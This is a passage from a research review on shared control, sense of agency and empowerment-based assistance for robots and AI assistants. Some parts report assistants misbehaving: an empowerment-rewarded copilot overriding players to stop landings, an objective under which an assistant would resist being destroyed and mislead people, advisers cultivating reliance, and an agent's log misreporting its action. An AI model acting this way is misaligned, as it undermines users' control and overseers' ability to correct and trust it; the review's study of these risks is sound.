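The tolerance τ runs from 0, where the machine always takes the action it rates highest, to 1, where it always obeys. This is the same threshold as in the wildfire menus, with τ in place of ε, except that the machine also makes the choice from the menu. With some invented values for the table example, the person's push to the left has these results:

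| Action | Q′ as a share of the best | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.35 | τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-right, to the bottle | 1.0 | Executed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Right | 0.8 | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Forward-left, to the cup | 0.7 | Excluded | Executed | Allowed |
| Left | 0.6 | Excluded | Excluded | Executed |
| Forward, into the glass | 0.1 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

The hand avoids the glass at every setting shown because the rule checks the action the hand will execute. But at a tolerance of 0.1, the person pushes left and the hand goes right. If the machine misidentifies the person's goal, a low tolerance still prevents a collision but doesn't make the hand follow that goal.

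Systems also differ in what happens when the person lets go. In Collier and colleagues' robot arm, the joystick sets the speed and the average sets only the direction, so the person can stop the arm by releasing the joystick. In two other systems, letting go gives the machine full control. With Javdani and colleagues' method the arm continues towards the likely goals, and Reddy and colleagues set the tolerance to zero when the person presses no key.

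### Commands as instructions and as clues

Reddy and colleagues' method does not need a list of possible goals. A neural network takes the person's command as one of its inputs and learns action values from experience. Part of the reward is known in advance, such as a penalty for tilting or flying too fast. The rest depends on whether the attempt achieved what the person wanted, which the person can report by pressing a button once.

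A test of the method used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two visible flags. One simulated pilot flew well but reacted slowly. With assistance, its successful landings rose from 15% to 29% of attempts, and its crashes fell from 75% to 19%. The machine alone landed in the right place only 3% of the time because, unlike the player, it had no data on the flags' position.

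The best tolerance depended on what was wrong with the pilot's commands. It was around 0.5 for the slow pilot and zero for another simulated pilot, which steered towards the landing site but ignored gravity and never used the main engine. Zero worked best for the second pilot because its commands were useful as clues about the destination but not as instructions for flying. A person in the same position could strongly influence where the craft lands even if the system obeyed none of their commands.

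Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with assistance, at a tolerance of 0.6. Each landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with assistance. Assisted players also landed more often than the machine did alone, but they crashed more often too. Some found the assistance inconsistent and thought it gave too much weight to keeping the craft steady.

In one trial, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera facing a particular object. The system had the pad's location but not which object to face. Here the tolerance was 1 whenever the person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the system executed every command exactly and flew the drone itself the rest of the time. This let the person switch between manual and automatic control rather than blending the two. People used it sensibly, turning the camera first and then leaving the landing to the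 system.

### Pretrained robot policies

Since 2025, many researchers have started from general-purpose robot policies instead of training an assistant for each task. *Vision-language-action models* learn from large collections of robot data to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They can do many tasks but often fail when objects are in unfamiliar places. A person can correct a movement either after the model has chosen it or while the model is still generating it.

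*SAPS*, the 2026 study with a pretrained robot policy mentioned earlier, does the former. It leaves the model alone and combines its final command with the person's. One version uses equal weights whenever the person is steering. Another sets the machine's weight by how well the two commands agree:

α = 1 / (1 + exp(−6 · cos θ))

where θ is the angle between the commands. If they point the same way, the machine gets 99.8% of the weight. At a right angle each gets half, and if they are opposite the person gets 99.8%. In the table example, where the angle is 135 degrees, the person would get 98.6% and the hand would go left almost exactly as commanded. A third version gives the person complete control whenever they touch the joystick.

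Besides the simulated robot, 13 of the 14 participants also used a real arm. Workload is out of 100.

| Method | Success, simulated | Success, real | Workload, simulated | Workload, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Person alone | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Equal weights | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Weight set by agreement | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |
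| Person takes over | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |

Giving the person's and the machine's commands equal weight brought no benefit in simulation, probably because one task required long movements in the opposite direction to the machine's. Equal and opposite commands cancel out, so the arm hardly moves. The two versions that give way to the person avoided this problem. On the real arm, where people were steering less than half the time, nobody ranked steering without help first.

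Other methods combine the person's command with the process that generates the movement. Several use *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into realistic actions by removing the noise in stages. Adding some noise to a clumsy command and then removing it produces a similar command that looks more like the skilled examples in the training data. The *SAPS* paper describes a 2023 system that works this way and a 2025 successor, FlashBack, that is fast enough for real-time control. Assistron (2026) identifies which phases of a task need a person's help and uses their commands to guide an existing vision-language-action model as it generates movements. Flow Reversal Steering (2026) converts a rough command into a similar action that the model has already learned.

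Like Reddy and colleagues' rule, these methods stay close to what the person commanded. But many of them judge whether an action is acceptable by its similarity to the training data instead of by its expected value. This should help someone whose hand shakes while reaching for a cup. It may hinder someone who wants to do something unusual, since unusual actions and clumsy ones can both differ from the data.

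Many assistive arms have a joystick that controls only two directions at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes to move, lift and rotate the hand. LAMS (2025) uses a language model to switch modes. The user still controls every movement, so this saves effort without changing where the arm goes.

### Less effort and less felt control

Javdani and colleagues compared their method, which helps with several goals at once, with a weighted average that helps only when confident of a single goal. Ten people with experience in robotics used both to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster and moved the joystick less with the method that helps with several goals, but felt significantly more in control with the weighted average. They also leaned towards preferring the average, with a mean rating of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the average) to 7 (strong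 preference for the other method). With so few people, this preference was not statistically significant.

One participant admitted to being faster but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own". Opinions may have differed because people worked with the robot differently. In the recordings, some of the people who liked the extra help let the robot do most of the moving and pushed only to indicate which object they wanted. Those who preferred the average often pushed against the robot because it was taking a different route from theirs, but they still finished faster with the extra help.

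In the second study, which used a harder task, Javdani and colleagues asked 23 able-bodied people to position a fork above one of three bites of food. They analysed data from 22 of them. The joystick controlled two directions at a time, and a button changed the mode. Each person tried each of four methods five times.

| Method | Success | Time | Joystick input | Felt control | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
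| Direct control | Significantly lower than with help for several goals | Slow | Most | Highest | Above the average and full automation, but not significantly |
| Weighted average | Significantly lower than with help for several goals | No significant difference from direct control | Second most | Second highest | Lowest |
| Help for several goals | Highest | Second fastest, 18.5 seconds on average | Second least | Second lowest | Significantly above the weighted average |
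| Full automation | Slightly below help for several goals, not significantly | Fastest | Least | Lowest | Below direct control, but not significantly |

People felt less in control with every increase in assistance, and all the differences were significant. This time, though, they preferred the shared method that gave more help. The timing of the help probably explains much of the change. The hardest part was turning the fork to point downwards, which took several mode switches and came at the start, before it was clear which bite the person wanted. With the weighted average, help began after a mean of 29.4 seconds, longer than people needed for the whole task with the method that helped with several goals. By then they had turned the fork themselves. The method that helped with several goals turned the fork straight away, because every bite required it, and 8 of the 22 people never had to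 switch modes.

The success rate for full automation does not reflect whether people got the food they wanted, because the robot chose the bite. With the other methods, people named a bite in advance, and success meant getting that bite. One participant called full automation the fastest and easiest method but complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

People also judged failures differently depending on how much control they had. Of the eight people for whom full automation failed, five commented on the algorithm. Of the 19 who failed under direct control, only two commented on their own performance, and others blamed the joystick or their view of the plate. With the two shared methods, people did not blame the algorithm for its mistakes. Sharing control may therefore make people more forgiving of a machine, even when it is at fault.

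### How researchers measure the sense of agency

Researchers usually measure the sense of agency by asking people about it. Collier and colleagues had people rate four statements on a five-point scale, including that they felt they were controlling the arm and that it moved as they intended. These ratings capture a person's considered judgement of their control, which may differ from their immediate feeling of it.

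Sense of agency can be measured indirectly through *intentional binding*. People press a button, something happens after a short delay, and they estimate the length of the delay. They tend to underestimate it when they caused the event themselves, so shorter estimates suggest a stronger sense of agency. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) note in *Preserving Sense of Agency* that recent work has questioned whether such implicit measures predict how people get on with a technology.

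Neither measure lets a robot detect during a task that its user is starting to feel sidelined. For this, Collier and colleagues propose using the angle between the person's command and the command the robot executes. The idea comes from the *comparator model*, which holds that people compare what happens with what they expected and feel less agency when the two differ. In the table example, the equally weighted average turns the hand about 68 degrees away from the person's push. Helping with both goals turns it about 44 degrees, and Reddy and colleagues' rule turns it between 0 and 135 degrees, depending on the tolerance.

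Collier and colleagues tested this with 24 people who reached for objects with a robot arm. In the first part, they set the machine's weight α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants which. Sense of agency fell as the weight rose, and high angles mostly went with low ratings. Participants could usually tell apart weights that differed by 0.2 but not those that differed by 0.1, so a robot could perhaps add a little help without people noticing.

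Sense of agency was also higher when the arm took a longer, less efficient path (a correlation of 0.52). Giving the machine more weight both straightened the path and left people with less of the steering, so the correlation doesn't mean that feeling in control makes people perform worse. In some attempts with a high machine weight, people took nearly the shortest path and still rated their agency above neutral.

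In the second part, participants set the weight themselves with a dial, which they could turn at any time. In 54% of the 192 attempts the average setting was close to one half, in 20% it was near full automation, and in 5% people chose direct control. But the dial started at one half, and in two thirds of attempts participants didn't move it after setting off. Only 16% of attempts included a change large enough for people to notice. Many people may have accepted the default because it is hard to steer with one hand and adjust a dial with the other, and control over the assistance is worth little if using it takes too much attention.

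### When blending makes no difference

Blending doesn't always reduce felt control. When Kalliokoski and colleagues compared sharing control of a remote robot with switching it, they found no significant difference in felt control. Average ratings were 5.3 for sharing and 5.1 for switching in the first experiment, and 5.45 for sharing and 5.65 for switching in the second, where people also had to spot animals. Participants were almost evenly split on which they preferred. On most measures, the statistical analysis favoured "no difference" over "some difference" by about five to one, which is stronger evidence than a non-significant result alone.

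One reason may be that the robot drove itself by default under both methods, so participants were comparing two ways of intervening. The design of the shared method probably also helped. In an earlier version, the robot returned to its own route as soon as the person stopped steering, and people complained of "fighting against the robot". In the new version, pushing the joystick to the left made the route planner more likely to choose paths on that side, and this effect lasted after the person let go.

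A person can also influence a robot before it starts moving. Yang and colleagues described four household robots to 21 people and asked how much agency they would feel with each. From the answers, they fitted a statistical model that predicts these ratings out of five:

| Robot | Predicted sense of agency |
|---|---|
| The user steers it remotely | 3.4 |
| It acts by itself after learning from the user's demonstrations | 2.5 |
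| It acts by itself with the manufacturer's program | 1.5 |
| A professional steers it remotely | 1.4 |

Involving a third party lowered the ratings more than letting the robot act by itself did. When a professional steers the robot, a human is in control at every moment, but that human is not the user. For a user who fully trusts the professional, the predicted rating rises to 2.6, about the same as for the robot that the user has taught.

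This comparison has a flaw. The description of the taught robot said the user could take over with a controller if they were unhappy with it, while the description of the manufacturer's robot mentioned no such option and said it might start tasks without being asked. Some of the difference may come from the right to take over rather than from the teaching. The participants had also never used any of these robots.

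Preferences depended on the stakes. For watering plants or fetching the mail, most people wanted one of the two robots that act on their own. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery, they overwhelmingly wanted to steer the robot themselves. But some ranked the robot they would have to steer lower because they doubted they could steer it well, which is a good reason to want help with a risky task.

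### People who depend on assistive robots

Most of these studies involved able-bodied people, and Collier and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently. The few studies with disabled participants also found that many want to keep control, even when it takes effort.

In *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (2012), Kim and colleagues had people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm under manual control or full automation over three weeks. According to Collier and colleagues' summary, automation required significantly less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Javdani and colleagues add that the two methods took about the same time. In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (2020), Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied robot-assisted feeding with people who have mobility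 impairments. These participants also tended to prefer methods that took more effort but gave them more control.

The *SAPS* researchers tested their system at home with a man who has had quadriplegia for 20 years. On the real robot, combining his commands with the machine's cut his task times by 15.5% with no change in success. But he found it more work than steering alone, with workload scores of 37 to 44 versus 27.5, and he ranked steering alone first. He was an expert at controlling robots and had no training with the new system, so a beginner might well have felt differently.

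These findings do not mean that disabled people should get less automation. The studies compare ways of using a robot, and people can prefer manual control only if they are able to use it. Javdani and colleagues cite interviews in which owners of assistive arms said they generally don't try to eat with them because it takes too much effort. For them, the realistic alternative to automation is often being fed by another person. A robot that turns the fork automatically takes away some control over the arm, but it may let its user control when they eat and which bite comes next.

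This also suggests which parts of the task to automate. Few people are likely to care about rotating the fork themselves, but many care about getting the marshmallow. Assistance that suits every possible bite can rotate the fork and leave the choice of food to the user. This reduces effort without taking over the decision that matters most. But preferences vary too much for one setting to suit everyone. In a study of 17 people, four with spinal cord injuries, also cited in the *SAPS* paper, some participants chose to keep more control than was best for their performance.

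### Felt control and influence on the outcome

To find out how much influence a person actually has, one can ask whether the result would have been different if they had wanted something else. The drone trial tested this fairly directly. The researchers picked an object at random for each flight and told the person but not the machine, so the camera could reliably end up facing the right way only if the person's commands had an effect. (*Empowerment*, the subject of the next section, extends this idea to all the future states a person could bring about.)

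People can feel little control even when they have this kind of influence. In the grasping study, people felt less in control when the robot helped with several goals, but they still picked up the object they wanted. Their ratings of whether the robot did what they wanted also differed less than their ratings of control. In Collier and colleagues' study, the robot had only one object to reach for, and the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, so participants who lost influence over the arm's path could still stop it at any time.

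Collier and colleagues also cite several studies in which automation strengthened the sense of agency. In one, people took credit for an improvement that came from the assistance, even though they knew they were being assisted. A designer who measured only the sense of agency could raise it by making the assistance harder to notice, without giving people any more control.

In the feeding study, people sometimes had too little influence. The camera sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite. A person could see the error and move the fork to the right place, but the assistance kept pulling it back to the wrong one. Some people corrected the error anyway, which may be why this method succeeded slightly more often than full automation. Javdani and colleagues suggest detecting such struggles and reducing the assistance in response.

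These problems need different solutions. Practice or an explanation may be enough for someone who feels sidelined by a robot that is doing what they want. One participant in the grasping study came to like the extra help a little after learning how it behaved. But if the robot keeps returning a fork to the wrong spot, it needs to give way when the user pushes.

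## Assistance that aims to widen a person's options

Many of the assistants described so far act on a guess about the person's goal, and they can do harm when the guess is wrong. In *AvE* (short for "assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed that an assistant should increase the person's ability to affect their surroundings instead of guessing their goal. For example, if heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path so the person can walk through, rather than carry them to wherever it thinks they are going.

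In another of their examples, a robot operates four doors, and a person wants to go through door C. A robot that guesses the person's goal mistakenly chooses B and opens only that door. A robot that widens the person's options opens both B and C. It leaves A closed because the person can't fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

### Measuring influence in bits

Du and colleagues base their method on *empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about future states:

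E(s) = max I(A; S_T | s) = max [H(S_T | s) − H(S_T | A, s)]

A is a sequence of T actions starting in state s, and S_T is the state after those actions. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about S_T, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns which actions the person took. The maximum covers every possible way of choosing the actions, so empowerment depends on what the person could do rather than what they usually do.

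Suppose a person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room. If they pick each door equally often, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about which room they will enter and none after learning which door they chose, so the person's empowerment is 2 bits. If one door is blocked and anyone who tries it ends up in the room next door, the person can reach only three rooms, and their empowerment falls to log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

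Unreliable actions also lower empowerment. Suppose all four doors work, but a person in a wheelchair with a shaky joystick reaches the intended room only 90% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other three at random. Their empowerment is 1.37 bits, so steadying the joystick would raise it more than unblocking the door would raise the other person's. If chance alone decided the room, empowerment would be zero, even though the person would still visit all four.

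### AvE and the lunar lander

Du and colleagues first tested the idea on a grid where blocks trap a simulated person, who walks straight towards a goal whenever the way is clear. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. These are the results of 100 trials in which the person started in the centre with a block on each side:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Mean steps when successful |
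|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |

Inferring the goal works best with a short, correct list of candidates. Without one, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and neither moved again. Maximising empowerment avoids this deadlock because a block next to the person limits where they can go, but the person takes longer to reach the goal.

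Empowerment takes too long to calculate for a system that learns while someone plays, so Du and colleagues used a rough substitute in a test with real people. At each moment, the program simulates ten random flights and measures how widely their final positions spread. This measure doesn't separate positions the player can choose from those that chance produces, so it is a fair substitute only where randomness is about the same everywhere.

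The test used Lunar Lander, the game in which Reddy and colleagues had tried out shared control. The copilot could change the player's commands and could not see the landing site. Its reward was

R = R_original + c · E_person

where R_original depended on landing at the right site and c set the weight of the person's empowerment. Twenty people played 50 games with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the second term, in varying order and without knowing the difference. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other, a significant difference.

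Players also agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7). They gave it higher ratings for having enough control over the lander (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions asked. Their comments suggest that the copilot kept the craft slow and steady, which left them with less command of the sideways thrusters, but that most of them made good use of the stability.

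Both copilots in the study learned from rewards for landing in the right place, so the study doesn't show that an assistant can do without goals. Empowerment was a small bonus, with its weight c set to 0.001. When Du and colleagues made c too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. A hovering craft can still go anywhere, while a landed one has no options left, so a copilot rewarded mostly for options has an incentive to prevent the landing.

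### Learning the measure from data

Simulating random futures becomes impractical as tasks get more complex. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead train neural networks to estimate a related quantity from recorded behaviour. They call it *effective empowerment*, and it is the information that the person's actions carry about future states when the person and the assistant behave as they actually do:

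E_effective = expected Σ γᵗ · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here a_t is the person's action at time t, s⁺ is a state at a random later time, and γ is a discount factor. One network learns to estimate how likely a future state is given the current state and both parties' actions. A second learns to estimate the same likelihood without seeing the person's action. The assistant's reward is the difference between the logarithms of the two estimates. If an observer gives each of the four rooms a 25% chance, seeing the person take the garden door might raise the garden's chance to 100%. That is a fourfold increase, which corresponds to log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

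On the grid with two blocks, this method eventually did as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With five or more blocks, it did much better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues also tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, it scored 91, compared with 69 for a random assistant and 39 for one that inferred the partner's reward. In another kitchen, the assistant followed its partner's lead by waiting for it to put an onion in an empty pot and then adding one to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full and finishing that one might have been quicker.

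Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward the person achieves. High empowerment therefore guarantees a minimum average reward. But this average covers goals spread evenly across everything a person might want, so someone with one particular goal could still do badly.

Using actual behaviour makes the measure practical, but it leaves out options the person never uses. A person who always takes the garden door has an effective empowerment of zero, because nobody learns anything from seeing them do it. An assistant that maximises this quantity gains nothing by keeping an emergency exit clear if the person never uses it, although the exit would count under the original definition. Myers and colleagues did not test their method with real people, who may use their options differently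 from the simulated partners.

### A coding assistant that stops at decisions

Programmers who use AI suggestions often accept a long block of code and then have to fix the part where the assistant made a wrong assumption. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) presents Empower, a method that trains a language model to write the predictable code and stop where the programmer has a decision to make.

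The stopping rule selects the training examples. Ellis and colleagues take a finished program, cut it at a random point and ask a second language model how likely each continuation is. The training target is the longest stretch of the real program that satisfies

−log π(next i tokens | program so far) < η

where tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model handles and π is the second model's probability. This is the same as requiring the stretch to have a probability above 2^−η. With η = 0.32, the limit is about 80%. If the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.40, the running product is 0.99, 0.96, 0.91 and 0.36, so the example ends after the third token. The second model doesn't see the problem that the program solves, only the code so far.

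Predictable actions give a person little empowerment because they can't carry much information. The information that the next token gives about the rest of the program is at most the uncertainty about the token itself. So a programmer who types predictable code has little influence at that moment, and gets to the influential choices sooner if the assistant types it. But a token can be hard to predict and still not matter, like the name of a temporary variable, so the assistant will sometimes stop for decisions that the programmer doesn't care about.

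Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. They scored each incorrect program as zero and each correct one as 0.999^(0.1 · tokens read + 0.5 · tokens written), which treats writing a token as five times as much effort as reading one. The table shows the results for one of the three assistant models.

| Assistant | Problems solved | Suggestions accepted | Score after effort |
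|---|---|---|---|
| Empower | 17.6% | 67.0% | 0.150 |
| Trained to write the next 20 tokens | 7.0% | 23.1% | 0.057 |
| Untrained, at most 10 tokens | 6.4% | 64.9% | 0.057 |
| Untrained, no limit | 6.4% | 38.3% | 0.055 |

Brevity alone doesn't explain this, because the simulated programmer accepted the untrained model's short suggestions almost as often as Empower's but solved far fewer problems with them. With a different model as the programmer, Empower again solved the most problems (28.2%, against 17.0% for the next best), even though the programmer accepted only 31.7% of its suggestions, compared with 53.7% of the untrained model's short ones. Acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how much an assistant helps.

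Eighteen people then tried Empower and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens, without knowing which was which. They worked alone on a Python problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on it with each assistant.

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred for use in practice | 78% | 22% |
| Judged more relevant (not significant) | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
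| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The preference and the differences in acceptance and deletions were statistically significant. By these figures, people accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's main benefit seems to be fewer interruptions. The drop in deletions is less impressive than it looks because Empower's suggestions were only about half as long. For the human study, Ellis and colleagues used a much looser threshold, η = 4, which lets a stretch continue until its probability falls to about 6%. The study didn't include another assistant that made short suggestions, so it can't separate the benefit to real people of stopping at decisions from the benefit of writing less.

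### When more options don't help

Reaching a goal often means giving up options, as the hovering copilot illustrates. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that maximised the family's empowerment would have a reason to hinder that decision. Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference, which would let an assistant keep options open while it is unsure of the person's goal and help them commit to it once it is clear.

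Options can also be too numerous to use. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that the usual measure ignores people's limited ability to choose well. They propose measuring a person's power by the goals the person could attain:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if it were their goal, reduced for delay, and the sum covers a wide range of possible goals. The exponent ζ, with a suggested value of 2, gives more weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Four goals that a person is certain to attain give 2 bits, as before, but four goals that each have a 50% chance give log₂(4 · 0.5²) = 0 bits.

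Suppose a person picks the option they want with probability e^β / (e^β + k − 1) from a menu of k options, where β measures how carefully they choose. With β = 3, and ignoring delay, the two measures compare as follows:

| Options | Chance of picking the one they want | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 1.60 bits | 2.00 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
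| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

By Heitzig and Potham's measure, the person in the day-trip task has the most power when choosing from 19 sights. A list of all 100 would leave them with slightly less power than a list of four. The best list size depends on a model of how people choose, and Heitzig and Potham have not yet tested the measure with people.

Neither measure reflects which options matter. Blocking the door to a broom cupboard reduces empowerment as much as blocking the door to the garden. Economists had the same problem measuring freedom of choice. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved that the only way to compare sets of options that satisfies three plausible axioms is to count the options in each, a principle they call naive. The count also depends on which options are treated as different. If a robot's description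 of the world records which chair a person sits on but not whether they are with friends, the robot will find many options in a room full of chairs.

An assistant could weight options by how much the person values them, as Amartya Sen's work on freedom suggests, but it would then have to learn the person's preferences, which empowerment was meant to avoid. Preferences can also adapt to a lack of options. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) describes Bob, who would rather be a doctor than a farmer until the government closes the medical schools and he comes to prefer farming. A measure that counts only his favourite option would then rate him as free as before. Costella argues that preferences can still be a sound basis for measuring freedom if we use them to judge whether an option helps a person express what they care about, which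 includes having alternatives to reject. An assistant that relies on preferences could stop restoring an option because the person has given up on it.

### Widening one person's options at another's expense

Empowerment usually counts the options of one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with movable boxes, and trained the assistant to help only the user. They then checked whether the bystander's effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows the share of 100 layouts in which it was:

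| What the assistant could do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts the assistant stayed on the bystander's goal. In others it left a box that trapped the bystander in a corner, because freeing them did nothing for the user. The assistant that inferred goals often froze the bystander, probably because the bystander's movements interfered with the user's progress. The one that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move about and gained less from freezing them. Both methods harmed the bystander, but empowerment did significantly less harm than goal inference when the assistant was most capable. The rates of harm come from crowded five-by-five grids and don't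 indicate how often assistants would harm bystanders in an office or a home.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where helping only the user had harmed the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user achieved significantly less, and the method does not determine how much weight each person should get.

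Heitzig and Potham give more weight to whoever has least. They combine the power of several people as

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

where a larger ξ means stronger protection for the weakest. With ξ = 1 and two people who have 1 bit each, P is −log₂(½ + ½) = 0. If one of them loses that bit, their term in the sum rises to 1, so P is negative however much power the other gains. An assistant with this objective would not take a bystander's last choice to give its user more. But it would also probably stop people from destroying it, since they would then lose its help for good, and it might mislead people about each other's behaviour if that helped them attain their goals. Widening people's options can thus conflict with their right to overrule the assistant.

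### Having options and acting on one's own goals

Empowerment is calculated from a person's actions, regardless of what prompts them. If an app tells someone which of the four doors to take and they always obey, their actions still lead reliably to four different rooms, so their empowerment is still 2 bits.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) does capture this loss, by measuring the value a person can guarantee whatever the adviser recommends. Suppose a person's own choice is worth 10 and the worst advice is worth 0. If they follow advice a fraction ε of the time, they can guarantee only 10 · (1 − ε) on average. In Oberman's model, ε grows as the adviser cultivates reliance, and an adviser rewarded for approval may gain from this. In one example, the adviser's best strategy is never to cultivate reliance in sessions of 15 rounds, but to do so in sessions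 of 16.

Philosophers often separate these two kinds of control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), freedom generally concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires behind the action are one's own. On Harry Frankfurt's influential account, to be autonomous a person must endorse the desire that moves them, meaning they want to act on it. Critics reply that manipulation can distort the endorsement as easily as the desire, so the endorsement would itself need endorsing, and so on without end. Others therefore also look at how the person came to have the desire.

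Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, apply the second idea to AI assistants. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs or their actions don't fit their values. The definition concerns what happens to a person, not how many options they have. By this standard, a prisoner can do well, and someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing.

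In 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of such disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand. Some users asked the assistant for the exact wording of romantic messages over 50 to 100 exchanges and apparently sent them unchanged. They could have written something else at any point, so counting their options would not have revealed the problem. Some people later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users also rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more positively than average, so an assistant trained on approval might learn to produce more of them.

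The distinction matters for an assistant like Empower, which treats a predictable step as one that the person can safely leave to the machine. That seems right for the closing lines of a loop. But a shopping assistant built on the same principle would predict that a smoker who is trying to quit will buy cigarettes and add them to the weekly order, even though they are the one item on the list that the smoker needs to make a decision about.

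## Checking advice and approving machine actions

If the shopping assistant has to show the smoker the weekly order before placing it, the smoker can still remove the cigarettes, but only if they read the order.

### What a person needs in order to check

To check a machine's work, a person has to see the relevant state, predict the proposed action's effects, have a standard to judge them by, and have enough time. People who supervise AI agents often lack at least one of these.

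A machine's description of its actions can differ from what is on the screen. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as planning a trip. One agent's activity list recorded a click on July 4th as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9th. Someone who read only the list would have approved the wrong date.

The consequences of an action can be hard to see from an approval prompt. A coding agent may ask to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. This example comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyzed 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 31 of the reports, an approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval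 prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line.

A person may lack a standard for checking an answer because they haven't decided what they want. In the first of three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the three people who spotted this wanted different calculations, such as the average price or the weekend price, so the same figure could be right for one of them and wrong for another.

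People who have enough time to check may still choose not to. One participant saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust the agent anyway.

### Late outcomes and misplaced blame

People judge an adviser partly by how its advice turns out. Outcomes are a poor guide in a sequential task because they come late and depend on everything that happened in between. If a doctor follows good advice to try a new treatment and then mishandles the next step, the advice will look bad.

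Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied how people revise their decisions in such a task. They analysed the games of 26 people who each commanded five aircraft in six simulated naval battles. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft should defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. The player had 30 seconds to decide. A battle lasted up to seven minutes, and the final score reflected all the decisions together.

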